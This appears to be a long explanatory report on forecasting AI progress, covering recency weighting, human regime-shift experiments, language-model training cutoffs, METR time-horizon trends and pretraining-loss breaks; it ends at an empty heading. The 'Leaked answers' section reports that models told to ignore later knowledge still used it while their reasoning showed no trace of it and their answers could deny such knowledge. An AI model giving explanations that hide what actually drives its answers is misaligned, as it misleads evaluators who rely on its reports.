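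Pooling can still mislead a forecaster for years. When models sorted scientific papers into subject categories, Llama 3.1 70B had the best all-time average in all 11 test years, but the reasoning version of Qwen3 32B was the best of the 19 models in ten of them.

To measure how much the text had changed, Thomas and colleagues also trained small models of 411 million parameters from scratch, each on web text from a single year. They tested every model on text from every year and subtracted the loss of the model trained on the test year, which removes the effect of some years' text being harder to predict. The extra loss rose smoothly as the gap between the training and test years grew. It rose faster when the training text was older than the test text, as it is in forecasting, than when it was newer.

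Training only on new text isn't always better. In a further experiment, training on the latest five years usually beat training on all years for predicting the next year's general web text and medical abstracts, but not for scientific papers on arXiv. Checking which option had done better on the latest year's text identified the better option for the next year 97% of the time. On general web text, a check made five years earlier was right 51% of the time, little better than chance.

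These measurements show unusually directly how evidence about AI ages, but they cover only the case where the models stay fixed and the questions change. The dates are those of the questions, not the tests, so a "forecast" for 2016 predicts how a model from 2024 or 2025 will do on material from 2016. This is roughly the problem of choosing a model to use next month, but the main difficulty in forecasting next year's best model is that better models will replace today's. Repeating Claude 3.5 Sonnet's ECI of 130 would have missed GPT-5's score by 20 points, and averaging past scores over a different window would not have fixed that.

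### When the newest data are the abnormal ones

Recency weighting assumes that the latest observations are the best guide to what comes next. The pandemic was an exception. In the spring of 2020, American employment and consumption moved by many times their usual monthly amounts. Exponential weighting with a decay of 0.8 gives the latest three observations 49% of the total weight, so an estimate made at the end of that spring would have put about half of its weight on those three months.

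In *How to Estimate a VAR after March 2020*, Lenza and Primiceri (2022) used vector autoregressions, which forecast several series from their own and each other's past values. They assumed that the relationships between the series had stayed the same but that the shocks had temporarily become much larger. Their model estimates how much larger the shocks were in March, April and May 2020, and lets their size shrink back toward normal afterwards. Older months keep their full weight in the estimates, but a month whose shocks are s times their usual size gets 1/s² of the usual weight, or 1% if the shocks are ten times their usual size.

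Treating the pandemic months as ordinary data badly distorted the estimated relationships. Dropping those months gave much the same relationships as giving them less weight, but it made the forecast intervals far too narrow, because the remaining data contained no evidence that such large shocks could happen or continue. Giving the months a small weight avoided both problems.

The method assumes that the relationships survived, which a forecaster in April 2020 could not have checked. Still, unlike a half-life, it distinguishes old data from data distorted by a temporary event. If a developer gives away its best model for a month, token counts from that month deserve little weight however recent they are, and the months before it may better predict usage after the offer ends.

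### Long horizons, short records and missing newcomers

Most of these tests forecast only one period ahead, which is the easiest setting for persistence and for fast discounting because a wrong slope adds little error over one period. Sprangers and colleagues forecast 18 months ahead, but they shifted only the level and left the growth rate unchanged, even though their software can also generate changes in trend. None of the comparisons of weighting methods therefore tests a recent change in growth rate with a target a year or more away, which is probably what a forecaster of AI capabilities fears most.

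The records were also long. Eklund and colleagues' simulated forecaster starts with 100 observations, and Boot and Pick's models always have 120 months. A monthly AI series that began with ChatGPT has about 48, and many AI series have fewer. In a separate experiment, Sprangers and colleagues shortened real series to their most recent part. With the shortest daily, monthly and quarterly histories, of 16 to 36 observations, a network trained only on artificial series had 26–34% less error than the same network trained on the series it was forecasting, but with full histories it had 7–17% more. Training on other series, even artificial ones, can evidently help when the history is short. But AutoETS beat both versions in nearly every case, so a forecaster with three years of data had little reason to use either.

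They also point out that their short histories were the most recent parts of mature series. A new product's first 36 months look different, with a launch, a steep climb and perhaps long gaps between sales.

This problem affects the backtests on real data. After adjusting for discontinued series and changes in classification, Boot and Pick had 130 series that ran without interruption from 1960 to 2015. Thomas and colleagues compared forecasts only where a model's scores had an unbroken history of at least five years or twelve months. Both choices are sensible, since a method needs data, but they exclude every newcomer, such as a company that began selling an AI model six months ago.

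## Experiments on how people and language models treat old evidence

People and language models make many AI forecasts by judgement rather than with a weighting formula. Psychologists study that judgement using invented processes, like those in the simulations of weighting methods, so that they can calculate how strongly a forecaster should react to the evidence.

### Detecting a switch between two urns

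Massey and Wu (2005), in *Detecting Regime Shifts*, gave 40 people a computer task with two urns, one holding mostly red balls and the other mostly blue. Each trial started with the red urn, and before every draw the computer might switch permanently to the blue urn. Participants saw ten balls, one at a time, and after each one estimated the probability that the switch had happened.

Throughout the trial, the screen showed the chance of a switch before each draw (2%, 5%, 10% or 20%) and the mix of colours, which set how clear the signals were. The majority colour made up 60%, 75% or 90% of each urn, so a draw from the blue urn was 1.5, 3 or 9 times as likely to be blue as a draw from the red one. Massey and Wu paid participants for accuracy and compared each change in a participant's answer with the change that Bayes' rule required from that person's previous answer.

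After seeing a blue ball, participants typically raised their estimate too little. With frequent switches and clear signals, the median increase was 12 percentage points when Bayes' rule required 23. With rare switches and noisy signals, it was 2 points instead of 6. The shortfall in percentage points was larger in the first case, as Massey and Wu had predicted, but participants also made a slightly larger fraction of the required change in that case.

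Their other two experiments are more convincing. In one, they chose the sequences so that the correct answer after the sixth ball was always close to 40%, 50% or 60%, whatever the urns and switching rate. Participants' answers still tended to be too high where switches were rare and signals noisy, and too low where switches were frequent and signals clear. In the other, 50 students predicted the colour of the next ball. In the most stable and noisy condition, they first predicted blue when the true chance of a switch averaged only 11%. In the least stable and clearest condition, they waited until it averaged 90%. A perfect forecaster changes her prediction once the chance passes 50%. But in the clearest condition a single blue ball raises the chance to 75% or more, so participants were less slow than the 90% suggests.

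Massey and Wu call this pattern system neglect. People react mainly to the signals and too little to how often the system producing them changes and how clear its signals are, so the same reaction is too weak in one setting and too strong in another. Practice helped a little early on, but the neglect lasted throughout the experiment.

### One update, worked through

Let q be the chance of a switch before each draw and d the number of times likelier a blue ball is under the blue urn. After one blue ball, Bayes' rule gives:

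odds of a switch = q/(1 − q) × d

If q is 1% and d is 1.5, the odds are 0.015, so the probability is 1.5%. If q is 10% and d is 9, the odds are 1, so the probability is 50%.

*Regime shift detection and neurocomputational substrates for under and overreactions to change* (Wang, Wu and Wu, 2026) repeated the task with 30 people in a brain scanner and estimated the values of q and d implied by their answers. On average, participants treated a switching rate of 1% as 3.7% and a rate of 10% as 6.5%. They treated a blue ball as 1.98 times more likely under the blue urn when the true figure was 1.5, and 3.5 times more likely when the true figure was 9. Putting these averages into the formula gives the "implied" columns below. For each further ball, the calculation adds the chance of a new switch before updating.

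| Blue balls in a row | Stable, noisy: Bayes | Stable, noisy: implied | Unstable, clear: Bayes | Unstable, clear: implied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5% | 7% | 50% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 19% | 92% | 54% |
| 3 | 7% | 36% | 99% | 82% |

In the stable case, participants judge a switch fairly likely after three blue balls, when it is still very improbable. In the unstable case, the typical participant needs two balls to draw the conclusion that one ball justifies.

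### The weights people use in demand forecasts

A forecaster more often has a series of numbers than a sequence of coloured balls. Kremer, Moritz and Siemsen (2011), in *Demand Forecasting Behavior*, had participants forecast the next value of a demand series that followed the local-level model, with random permanent changes and temporary noise. They used two sizes of noise (10 and 40) and three sizes of permanent change (0, 10 and 40). The best forecast is therefore exponential smoothing with the Kalman gain as its weight:

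best weight = 2/(1 + √(1 + 4/W))

W is the variance of the permanent changes divided by the variance of the noise. The experiment tests whether people use this weight.

Katok and Hyndman (2023), in *Replication Report for "Demand Forecasting Behavior"*, repeated two of the six conditions, both with noise of 10, at the University of Texas at Dallas. A second team repeated the same two at the University of Michigan.

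| Permanent changes | Best weight | Original participants | Texas | Michigan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| Large (40) | 0.94 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The new participants came somewhat closer to the best weights but made the same two errors. They reacted to noise when the level never moved, and relied on old values for too long when it moved a lot.

The weight of 0.39 alone overstates how much participants forgot. In the fitted model, their forecasts also return about 30% of the way towards a fixed level near 500 each period, so participants evidently kept some sense of the long-run average while overreacting to the latest number.

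Kremer and colleagues found that these errors reduced accuracy more in stable series than in unstable ones. Under the smoothing formulas, using 0.39 as a plain smoothing weight would raise the mean squared error by 24% in the first condition, while using 0.70 would raise it by only 7% in the second. When the level moves a lot, even the best forecast has a large error, so a poor weight adds relatively little.

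The bias is hard to train away. Vinakota (2023), in *Remediating system neglect in judgmental demand forecasting*, tested four remedies on an online group, and participants did worse with each of them than on the plain version of the task. Unlike in the original experiment, the way participants adjusted their forecasts did not predict their accuracy well. A forecaster may do better to estimate W and calculate the weight than to try to correct her instincts.

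### From the laboratory to AI forecasts

Nobody knows the monthly chance of a break in AI prices or capabilities. If a forecaster doubles her estimate of the growth rate after one impressive release, an observer therefore can't tell whether she has overreacted. Massey and Wu could tell with their participants because they knew the chance of a break. The urn experiments show that people underuse this number even when they can see it on the screen, but not how well people estimate it themselves.

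The overall strength of people's reactions doesn't carry over either, because it depends on the task. Participants mostly underreacted when they gave probabilities, but when they predicted colours they changed their minds 42% more often than Bayes' rule required. The relative error is more likely to carry over. A forecaster who reacts to all news the same way will probably revise too much after a surprising score on a small, noisy benchmark, and too little after a change in list prices, which developers announce exactly and change often.

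The urn task also had only two possible states, and participants knew both in advance. It is a reasonable model of a level shift of known size, but not of a new kind of seller entering the market, because the forecaster would first have to imagine what the new state could be.

Long horizons may make overreaction worse. In *Overreaction in Expectations* (Afrouzi, Kwon and colleagues, 2021), people forecast series generated by a process that never changed. They overreacted to the latest observation, especially when forecasting further ahead and when the series returned quickly to its average.

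Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2017), in *Over-reaction in Macroeconomic Expectations*, found that individual professional forecasters of economic and financial series also typically overreacted to their own news, while the average of their forecasts underreacted. This can happen because each forecaster has seen only part of the news. Suppose ten people each learn a different fact that justifies raising a forecast by one point. If each overreacts and raises it by two, the average rises by two points, although the ten facts together justify a rise of ten. The average of a survey on AI could therefore lag behind events even if most respondents overreacted to what they had learned.

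### Training cutoffs

Developers train a language model on text collected up to a certain date, the training cutoff. When the model forecasts, it has no later information unless someone supplies it. If a model with a cutoff of January 2026 forecasts December 2027 without searching, its newest evidence is almost two years older than the month it is forecasting.

Training data often has little about the last months before the cutoff too, because people keep writing about an event for years. *Are LLMs Prescient?* (Dai, Teehan and Ren, 2024) found that accuracy on questions about the news was already gradually declining in the months before several models' cutoffs. *TiEBe* (2025), a test of how well models recall world events, reports stable accuracy for 2015–2022 and a clear drop for 2023–2025, the period containing the models' cutoffs.

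Unless told otherwise, models also tend to treat the end of their training data as the present. Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, gave models the beginning of a sentence, such as "In 2024 there", and checked whether the next word was more likely to be in the past tense ("was") than in the present or future ("is", "will"). The year in which the likelier tense changed from past to present or future was within 0.85 years of the training cutoff on average across 13 models. Models trained to follow instructions also named a year close to the cutoff when asked for the date.

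Stating the date in the prompt only partly fixes this. In a small model trained to use such a prompt, it changed the year the model named in 94.6% of cases, but the model switched tense at the right year in only 1.7%. The best of the newer models switched at the right year in 53%. However, van Adrichem and colleagues tried every year from 1900 to 2250, and a forecaster usually needs a shift of only a year or two. When they gave the small model the year 2029, it did switch tense at 2029. They also tested grammar rather than forecasts, so their results don't prove that a model ignores the date when it forecasts, though they are a reason to check whether it does.

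### Leaked answers

The quickest way to test a forecaster is to ask about events that have already happened, but a language model may have read the outcome. Some researchers therefore tell the model to use only what it knew before an earlier date. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this instruction in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, using nine models and 477 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. They scored answers by the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

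The models did much better on questions resolved before their training cutoffs than on later ones, and telling them to ignore everything after January 2023 closed only 48% of this gap. The later questions were only slightly harder for human forecasters, who scored 0.243 on them and 0.232 on the earlier ones (lower is better). The leak is even clearer on questions from the last quarter of 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered that quarter, scored 0.136 on them, while GPT-5.1, whose cutoff was in September, scored 0.204. The two models did about equally well on questions that neither could have seen.

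Li and colleagues found almost no explicit references to later events in the models' reasoning, so reading it did not expose the problem. The models trained specifically to reason had the cleanest explanations but the largest remaining gap. A backtest in which a current model "forecasts" the AI market of 2023 would therefore be close to worthless, even if its reasoning looked careful.

Using only questions dated after a model's stated cutoff reduces the risk of leaked information but doesn't eliminate it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that a model's knowledge may extend a few months past that date, even if its answers deny knowledge of later events, and that its system prompt can contain newer information. The model's release date is a safer boundary, provided the system prompt hasn't been updated since. Leaks just after the cutoff also make accuracy seem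 to decline more steeply over time, because they raise accuracy on the earliest questions.

### How accuracy falls with distance

Dai and colleagues generated 31,510 questions from news articles published between 2020 and 2024. Over that period, the average accuracy of the models they tested fell from 65% to 51% on yes-or-no questions and from 58% to 52% on multiple-choice ones. Much of the period came before the models' cutoffs, so the declines reflect both weaker recall of past events and worse forecasting.

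Accuracy fell faster after the cutoff than before it in only six of ten comparisons, which covered five models with known cutoffs and two types of question. GPT-4's accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell by 4% per year before its cutoff and 19% per year after it, but on yes-or-no questions the annual decline slowed from 6% to 2%. All the models also began to decline faster around September 2021, although their cutoffs were up to three years apart, so the age of each model's knowledge can't explain that change. Dai and colleagues suspect that training data contain more text about the years before then.

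Other results conflict on whether accuracy declines as events get further from a model's training cutoff. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) reports a gradual decline from month to month, which fits the smooth rise in loss that Thomas and colleagues found in models trained on single years of text. *FOReCAst* (2025) found no systematic decline, but its example is GPT-2, a weak model whose data ended in 2017 and which may have had little forecasting ability to lose. A gradual decline seems likely for stronger models, but these tests don't give a half-life that a forecaster could use.

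### What search results repair

Dai and colleagues tested whether newer articles would help by giving models up to five per question, all published before the outcome, and varying the latest publication date allowed. More recent articles generally improved accuracy, but it still declined over time, and Llama 3 8B sometimes did worse with articles that predated its own cutoff than with no articles. Even when models received the article that contained the answer, most did somewhat worse on later questions, although the best accuracy was around 90%. Missing facts therefore explain much of the decline, but perhaps not all of it.

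Giving a model more articles does not always improve its forecasts. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, the benefit levelled off at about five articles. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) found that recent news sometimes made forecasts worse, because models gave too much weight to the latest reports, relied on rumours or lost track of how the question defined its terms. Treating a rumour like a confirmed report resembles the error people make with noisy signals.

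Most of the difficulty also remains when a model has background knowledge. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) separates the shortfall that earlier scientific information can repair from the shortfall that remains once the model has that information. For GPT-5.4's predictions of when events after its cutoff would happen, the repairable shortfall was 0.07 and the remaining shortfall was 0.44.

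*Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) had language models predict how scores would develop during AI runs, given the curve so far. No model beat the persistence forecast overall across the eight data sources. Giving GPT-5.6 Sol the full context as well as the curve raised its error by 27%, while Claude Opus 5 did about equally well either way. The models consistently beat persistence on two of the sources, but one of these had a time axis that nobody could have known until the run was over, which is another form of leak.

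*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) shows how quickly old comparisons can become less useful. Language-model judges compared a new model with older reference models to predict its capability. On science tasks, the squared error for new models from early 2026 was 0.25 with reference models from late 2025, 0.47 with those from early 2025, and 10.39 with those from 2023. Predicting older models from newer ones was about as hard as predicting newer models from older ones at the same distance. The 2023 references probably failed because they were too different from the 2026 models, so references of the same age might still have worked if progress had been slower.

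## Trends fitted to AI capability data

A forecaster who distrusts her own judgement can fit a line to measured capabilities and extend it. She still has to decide how much of the past data to use, and with AI data that decision can change the forecast severalfold.

### One record, three growth rates

Time horizons have grown roughly exponentially, so forecasters usually fit a straight line to their logarithm and express its slope as a doubling time. A horizon of H that doubles every d days will be H × 2^(t/d) after t days. In January 2026, METR published doubling times for three windows of the same record. The table projects each trend forward from Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of 320 minutes.

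| Models used | Doubling time (days) | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole record, from 2019 | 196.5 | 19 hours | 70 hours |
| From 2023 | 130.8 | 37 hours | 255 hours |
| From 2024 | 88.6 | 93 hours | 1,600 hours |

After two years, the trend fitted to the shortest window implies that AI can complete tasks that take a person 40 weeks of work, while the trend fitted to the longest implies less than two weeks. METR's confidence interval for the doubling time in the 2023 window is 107 to 161 days, which implies task lengths of 26 to 57 hours after one year. That range is much narrower than the gap between the windows' forecasts because METR calculated the interval by resampling tasks and test runs, which doesn't allow for a change in the growth rate.

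The starting point is uncertain too. The interval for Opus 4.5 is 170 to 729 minutes, and starting from its low or high end instead of the central estimate would multiply every forecast by 0.5 or 2.3. That factor stays the same however far ahead the forecast is, while the error from a wrong doubling time grows each year.

None of the windows is obviously right. METR did not retest GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 on its new tasks, so the estimate for the whole record combines their old scores with newer models' scores on the new tasks. The 2023 window contains only 11 models that set a record when they came out. The 2024 window has fewer, and METR gives no interval for it.

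### Why the November figures don't settle it

Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025, so the one-year forecasts were for November 2026. That month, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported METR's new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours, and horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

The longer windows appear to have done best, since 27 hours lies between their forecasts and far below 93 hours, but the new figures are inconsistent with the old one. Going from 320 minutes to 27 hours in a year means doubling every 5.1 months. If horizons had doubled every 3.6 months from 320 minutes, they would have reached 54 hours.

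The likely reason is that METR measured the 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. If Opus 4.5 would score only 160 minutes on those tasks, the year's growth would be tenfold instead of fivefold, a doubling every 3.6 months. A drop of that size in a model's score would not be unusual, since METR's previous change of tasks and software reduced its estimate for one version of GPT-4 by 57%.

Testing the newest models on the January tasks would not help much. According to a research note from METR, none of those tasks takes a person more than 30 hours, so they provide little basis for distinguishing a horizon of 37 hours from one of 93. Testing Opus 4.5 on the November tasks would be better because it would give a consistent starting point, although the three doubling times would still come from the old tasks.

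### How tasks and assumptions move the trend

The change of tasks in January 2026 also shortened the estimated doubling time for models since 2023, from 165.3 days to 130.8. At the old rate, 320 minutes would grow to 25 hours in a year. At the new rate, it would grow to 37 hours. The two fits use slightly different sets of models, but the change in testing software had little effect. When METR ran three models on the new tasks with both the old and new software, o3 scored 116 and 119 minutes, and the other two models' scores each changed by about a minute. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

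Modelling assumptions matter most for the strongest models, because few tasks are hard enough to show where they start to fail. METR's research note gives the effects on Claude Opus 4.6, whose estimated horizon was 12 hours in March 2026:

| Change in the analysis | Effect on the 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Other reasonable success curves | Up to 35% lower |
| Leaving out publicly available tasks | 40% lower |
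| Correcting for errors in the task lengths | About 30% lower, but anything from 0% to 60% is possible |

METR's standard method assumes that a model's chance of success falls along an S-shaped curve as tasks get longer. On this curve, a strong model should almost never fail a very short task, but in practice it sometimes does. To accommodate those failures, the method fits a flatter curve, which crosses 50% at a longer task length and so gives a longer estimated horizon. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task under 15 minutes, the model's estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change only added successes.

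The 40% drop comes almost entirely from five public AI research tasks on which Opus 4.6 did unusually well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on these tasks. METR thinks the result shows how much a few tasks can matter. It considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction.

Uncertainty about how long people take to complete tasks affects estimates of AI time horizons more than estimates of their growth rate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for this uncertainty. Including people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because an error that multiplies all horizons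 by the same factor does not change their growth rate. This might not hold if METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, which ErnestScribbler could not test.

Errors that affect only the newest models change the slope, especially in a short window. A correction that lowers the latest horizon by 35% removes 0.62 of a doubling. Using only the first and last points, that lengthens a doubling time of 131 days by 8% over a three-year window, and one of 88.6 days by 18% over a one-year window. A forecaster who shortens her window to follow a recent change therefore relies more on the least certain measurements.

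### The evidence for a break in 2024

METR's estimated doubling time for AI time horizons gets shorter when the trend is fitted to data from a later start date, which suggests that growth sped up. The earliest sign of faster growth in 2024 came from only six data points. *METR Time Horizons* (2026) later estimated growth at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024.

In the forum discussion *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, one participant checked whether a line with a bend fitted better than a straight one. Another replied that an extra parameter always improves the fit. With 11 models, a bend improves the Bayesian information criterion, which penalises extra parameters, only if it reduces the sum of squared residuals by at least 35%.

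In April 2026, Epoch AI ran a more demanding test, fitting eight curves to each of four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on the coding benchmark WeirdML. The curves included a straight line, a line with at most one bend, and several that keep getting steeper. Epoch backtested the curves and judged them mainly by their forecast errors over the six months following the data used for each fit.

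Separate lines for reasoning models and other models described the data best on every measure except WeirdML. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. Epoch reached the same broad conclusion with four different selections of the data, including one with only record-setting models and one with only the main numbered releases.

WeirdML showed no acceleration. The benchmark gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch suggests that developers have not aimed their recent training at such conditions. However, WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the analysis could easily have missed an acceleration. The measures that did accelerate mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works well. Abilities that are harder to check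 may not have sped up as much.

Epoch's test also involves some hindsight. Epoch estimated each curve only from earlier data, but it chose the list of curves in 2026. In June 2024, when the test on the ECI begins, a forecaster would not have known to draw a separate line for reasoning models, because OpenAI released its first one, o1, that September. Although the result is good evidence that growth changed in 2024, it only weakly supports the claim that anyone could have predicted the change this way.

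### Whether the scale created the bend

A bend in a trend can also come from the scale used to measure it. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. They found that tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes were all about equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

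The easy stretch probably didn't create the 2024 break, though the timing makes the objection serious. METR estimated a time horizon of about 5 minutes for GPT-4o, from May 2024, and 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, so models crossed the easy stretch just when growth seemed to speed up. But Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability from its results on all the tasks, and after rescaling, those estimates were almost identical to METR's horizons. METR's simpler method therefore evidently smooths over the easy stretch. The ECI, which doesn't use human time, also has a break at about the same date.

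The problem could return with longer tasks. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason for the relation between human time and difficulty to stay the same beyond the current limit of about 30 hours. If tasks of 30 to 100 hours turn out to be about equally hard for AI, horizons could rise quickly through that range even if the pace of research doesn't change.

### Curves that agree about the past

Epoch found that several accelerating curves predicted each measure about as well as the pair of lines, so it could not give a precise growth rate. An example shows how much this matters. Suppose a capability index gains 8 points a year for two years and 16 a year for the next two, which is roughly the change in the frontier ECI. Fitting a quadratic curve to those four years, with time t in years since the bend, gives:

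index = 1.5 + 12t + 1.875t²

Over the four years of data, the quadratic curve and the bent line are never more than 1.5 points apart. A single model's ECI score can be uncertain by about two points, so it would be hard to distinguish the two using the data. The quadratic forecast is 6.4 points above the bent line's one year after the data end, and 15.5 points above it after two years. A hyperbola, another of Epoch's candidates, would go to infinity at a finite date.

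A confidence interval around one curve doesn't include uncertainty about the curve's shape. Ho and colleagues, whose method Epoch uses for the ECI, fitted a single straight line to the frontier and found a gain of 0.55 units a year on their own scale, with an interval from 0.45 to 0.67. That interval measures how well the data determine the slope if the trend is straight, so it can't account for a doubling of the rate partway through.

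The faster growth may also be temporary. *METR Time Horizons* argues that developers were quickly increasing the small share of computing they spent on reinforcement learning, and that growth will probably slow in 2026 or 2027 once this share is large. If growth then returned to its old rate, only a level shift would remain. For example, two years of tenfold annual growth instead of threefold would leave horizons at about 11 times the old trend. A forecast that extended the faster growth past the slowdown would overestimate horizons by an increasing factor.

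### OpenAI's pretraining loss in 2026

The dispute about more recent breaks starts with OpenAI's pretraining loss. In Cotra and Denain's two-segment fit, the loss has fallen about seven times as fast since February 2026 as before. The multiple depends on the method, and METR now gives a range of about four to ten, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report.

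The range is wide because the ratio divides the new slope by the old one, which at 0.022 a year is so close to zero that the result is unstable. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the loss as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. That 0.08 drop equals more than three and a half years of decline at the old fitted rate. Mowshowitz points out that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Before 2026 the series therefore looks more like one drop followed by a plateau than a steady decline. The fall since February is easier to interpret in loss per year than as a multiple of the old slope.

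One explanation is that OpenAI had research and computing power that it had not yet fully used. In *gw's Shortform*, a comment thread on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) notes that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Greg Brockman, the company's president, described a model from around March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition together. GPT-6.2 followed Spud by five or six months. Outsiders usually estimate that the largest training runs take three to four months, so gw thinks OpenAI had time to fix its pretraining problems, apply the accumulated research and then make fuller use of its computing power. gw doesn't claim to have proved this, but considers it the default explanation.

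If gw is right, neither segment gives the long-run rate. The loss fell by 0.022 a year for three years and then at a rate of 0.156 a year for nine months, a total of 0.183, or about 0.05 a year over the whole period. A forecaster who accepts the backlog explanation should therefore expect the loss to fall by roughly 0.05 a year once OpenAI has caught up, which is a third of the recent rate but more than twice the old one.

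The curve's shape might also come from the measurement. OpenAI changed its tokenizer with GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the published series may not correct for this. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so without a correction the change could have made the plateau after GPT-4 look flatter than it was. The change would not explain the steep fall in 2026, two years later.

The philosopher Toby Ord raised a different objection, that OpenAI measures loss on code while newer models train more on code. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (2026) provides some evidence against it. He measured the loss of 19 reasoning models with published weights on code, web text and a mixture of other data, adjusting for the models' different tokenizers. The three sets of results were closely related, and his conclusions about capability did not depend on which he used.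 He tested neither OpenAI's models nor its codebase, so his results weaken the objection but do not rule it out.

The most consequential explanation is that AI systems are themselves speeding up the research. Pachocki's post doesn't clearly support this as the cause of the fall in 2026, because it says a rapid series of AI-driven pretraining advances could conceivably come as soon as 2027. If AI assistance is the main cause, the fast rate should continue or increase, since the assistants keep improving.

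Anthropic's data help a little in choosing between these explanations. Kaplan published the company's loss curve on 4 December 2026, and METR judged that Anthropic's loss had also fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. According to Techkoll, METR attributes part of the difference to earlier years, when Anthropic's loss kept falling while OpenAI's was fairly flat. This supports gw's view that a plateau specific to OpenAI makes the break look unusually sharp. But OpenAI's backlog can't explain why Anthropic's loss also fell faster, so a shared cause, such as more computing power or AI assistance, may have contributed. The sizes of the two changes can't be compared because the companies use different data.

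### Why capability scores show no matching break

If base models suddenly began improving much faster, their benchmark scores should have risen faster too. In a note dated 5 December 2026, METR researchers Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich report no corresponding break in the trend of either the ECI or METR's own combined index, the METR Capability Index. Techkoll describes their possible explanation, which they published as a preliminary note with less review than METR's reports receive.

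They suggest that a model's results depend on how well its base model predicts text and how well it uses additional output tokens, for example to reason at length before answering. Both indices let models use many output tokens, so scores can rise while the loss stays flat, as with GPT-4o and o3. Kaplan describes the same pattern at Anthropic, where large-scale reinforcement learning greatly improved capabilities but hardly changed the loss.

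Ivanov's results suggest that about half of the progress at the frontier of open reasoning models came from something other than lower loss. He predicted each model's ECI from its loss and release date, and found that models released a year later scored 6.9 points higher at the same loss. The frontier rose 13.3 points a year.

METR's explanation also requires that OpenAI's gains from better token use slowed at about the time that its pretraining sped up. If those gains had continued at the earlier pace while loss fell faster, its models' scores should have accelerated instead of rising at a steady rate. The slowdown is plausible if OpenAI moved researchers and computing from token use to pretraining, but this is hard to check without data on both.

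A small acceleration could also have gone unnoticed. Epoch estimates that the frontier ECI has been rising by about 16.6 points a year. Raising that rate by a fifth in February would have added only 2.5 points by November. Doubling it would have added about 12, far more than the uncertainty in one model's score, so the ECI is good evidence against a sevenfold or even twofold acceleration in general capability.

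### When the leader changes

The frontier is the best score from any developer, so its trend can bend when a different developer takes the lead. nostalgebraist (2024) used this point to question whether AI progress had accelerated twice, in a November 2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that began in 2024.

The slope of the frontier ECI roughly doubled in mid-to-late 2024. When nostalgebraist separated the developers, the change appeared in OpenAI's models but not in Anthropic's. OpenAI then led for a while, so its trend and the frontier trend were almost the same. Anthropic's own slope roughly doubled in late 2025. Anthropic had been improving slightly faster than OpenAI before either change, so after both changes it was again the faster of the two, and it caught up. On this account, each company sped up once, by about a factor of two, so the frontier is not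 moving at four times its original rate.

In a hypothetical case, Laboratories A and B have the same score in mid-2024. Laboratory A gains 8 points a year until then and 16 a year afterwards. Laboratory B gains 12 points a year until the end of 2025 and 24 a year afterwards.

| | Mid-2024 | End of 2025 | End of September 2026 | Mid-2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory A | 130 | 154 | 166 | 178 |
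| Laboratory B | 130 | 148 | 166 | 184 |
| Frontier | 130 | 154 | 166 | 184 |

The frontier's growth rises from 16 to 24 points a year at the end of September 2026, although neither laboratory changed its pace that month. A forecaster who fits only the frontier since mid-2024 sees a perfectly straight line and predicts 178 for mid-2027. If she instead forecasts each laboratory separately and takes the higher result, she gets 184 and learns about B's acceleration nine months before it affects the frontier.

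A separate trend for each laboratory rests on fewer models than the combined series, and nostalgebraist admits that the data are sparse and noisy. nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic's trend changed in 2025 because the company made the same shift to large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning that OpenAI had made a year earlier. But Anthropic had released a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, well before its trend changed. The explanation works only if the amount of such training mattered, rather than its first use.

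### METR's case for AI-assisted acceleration

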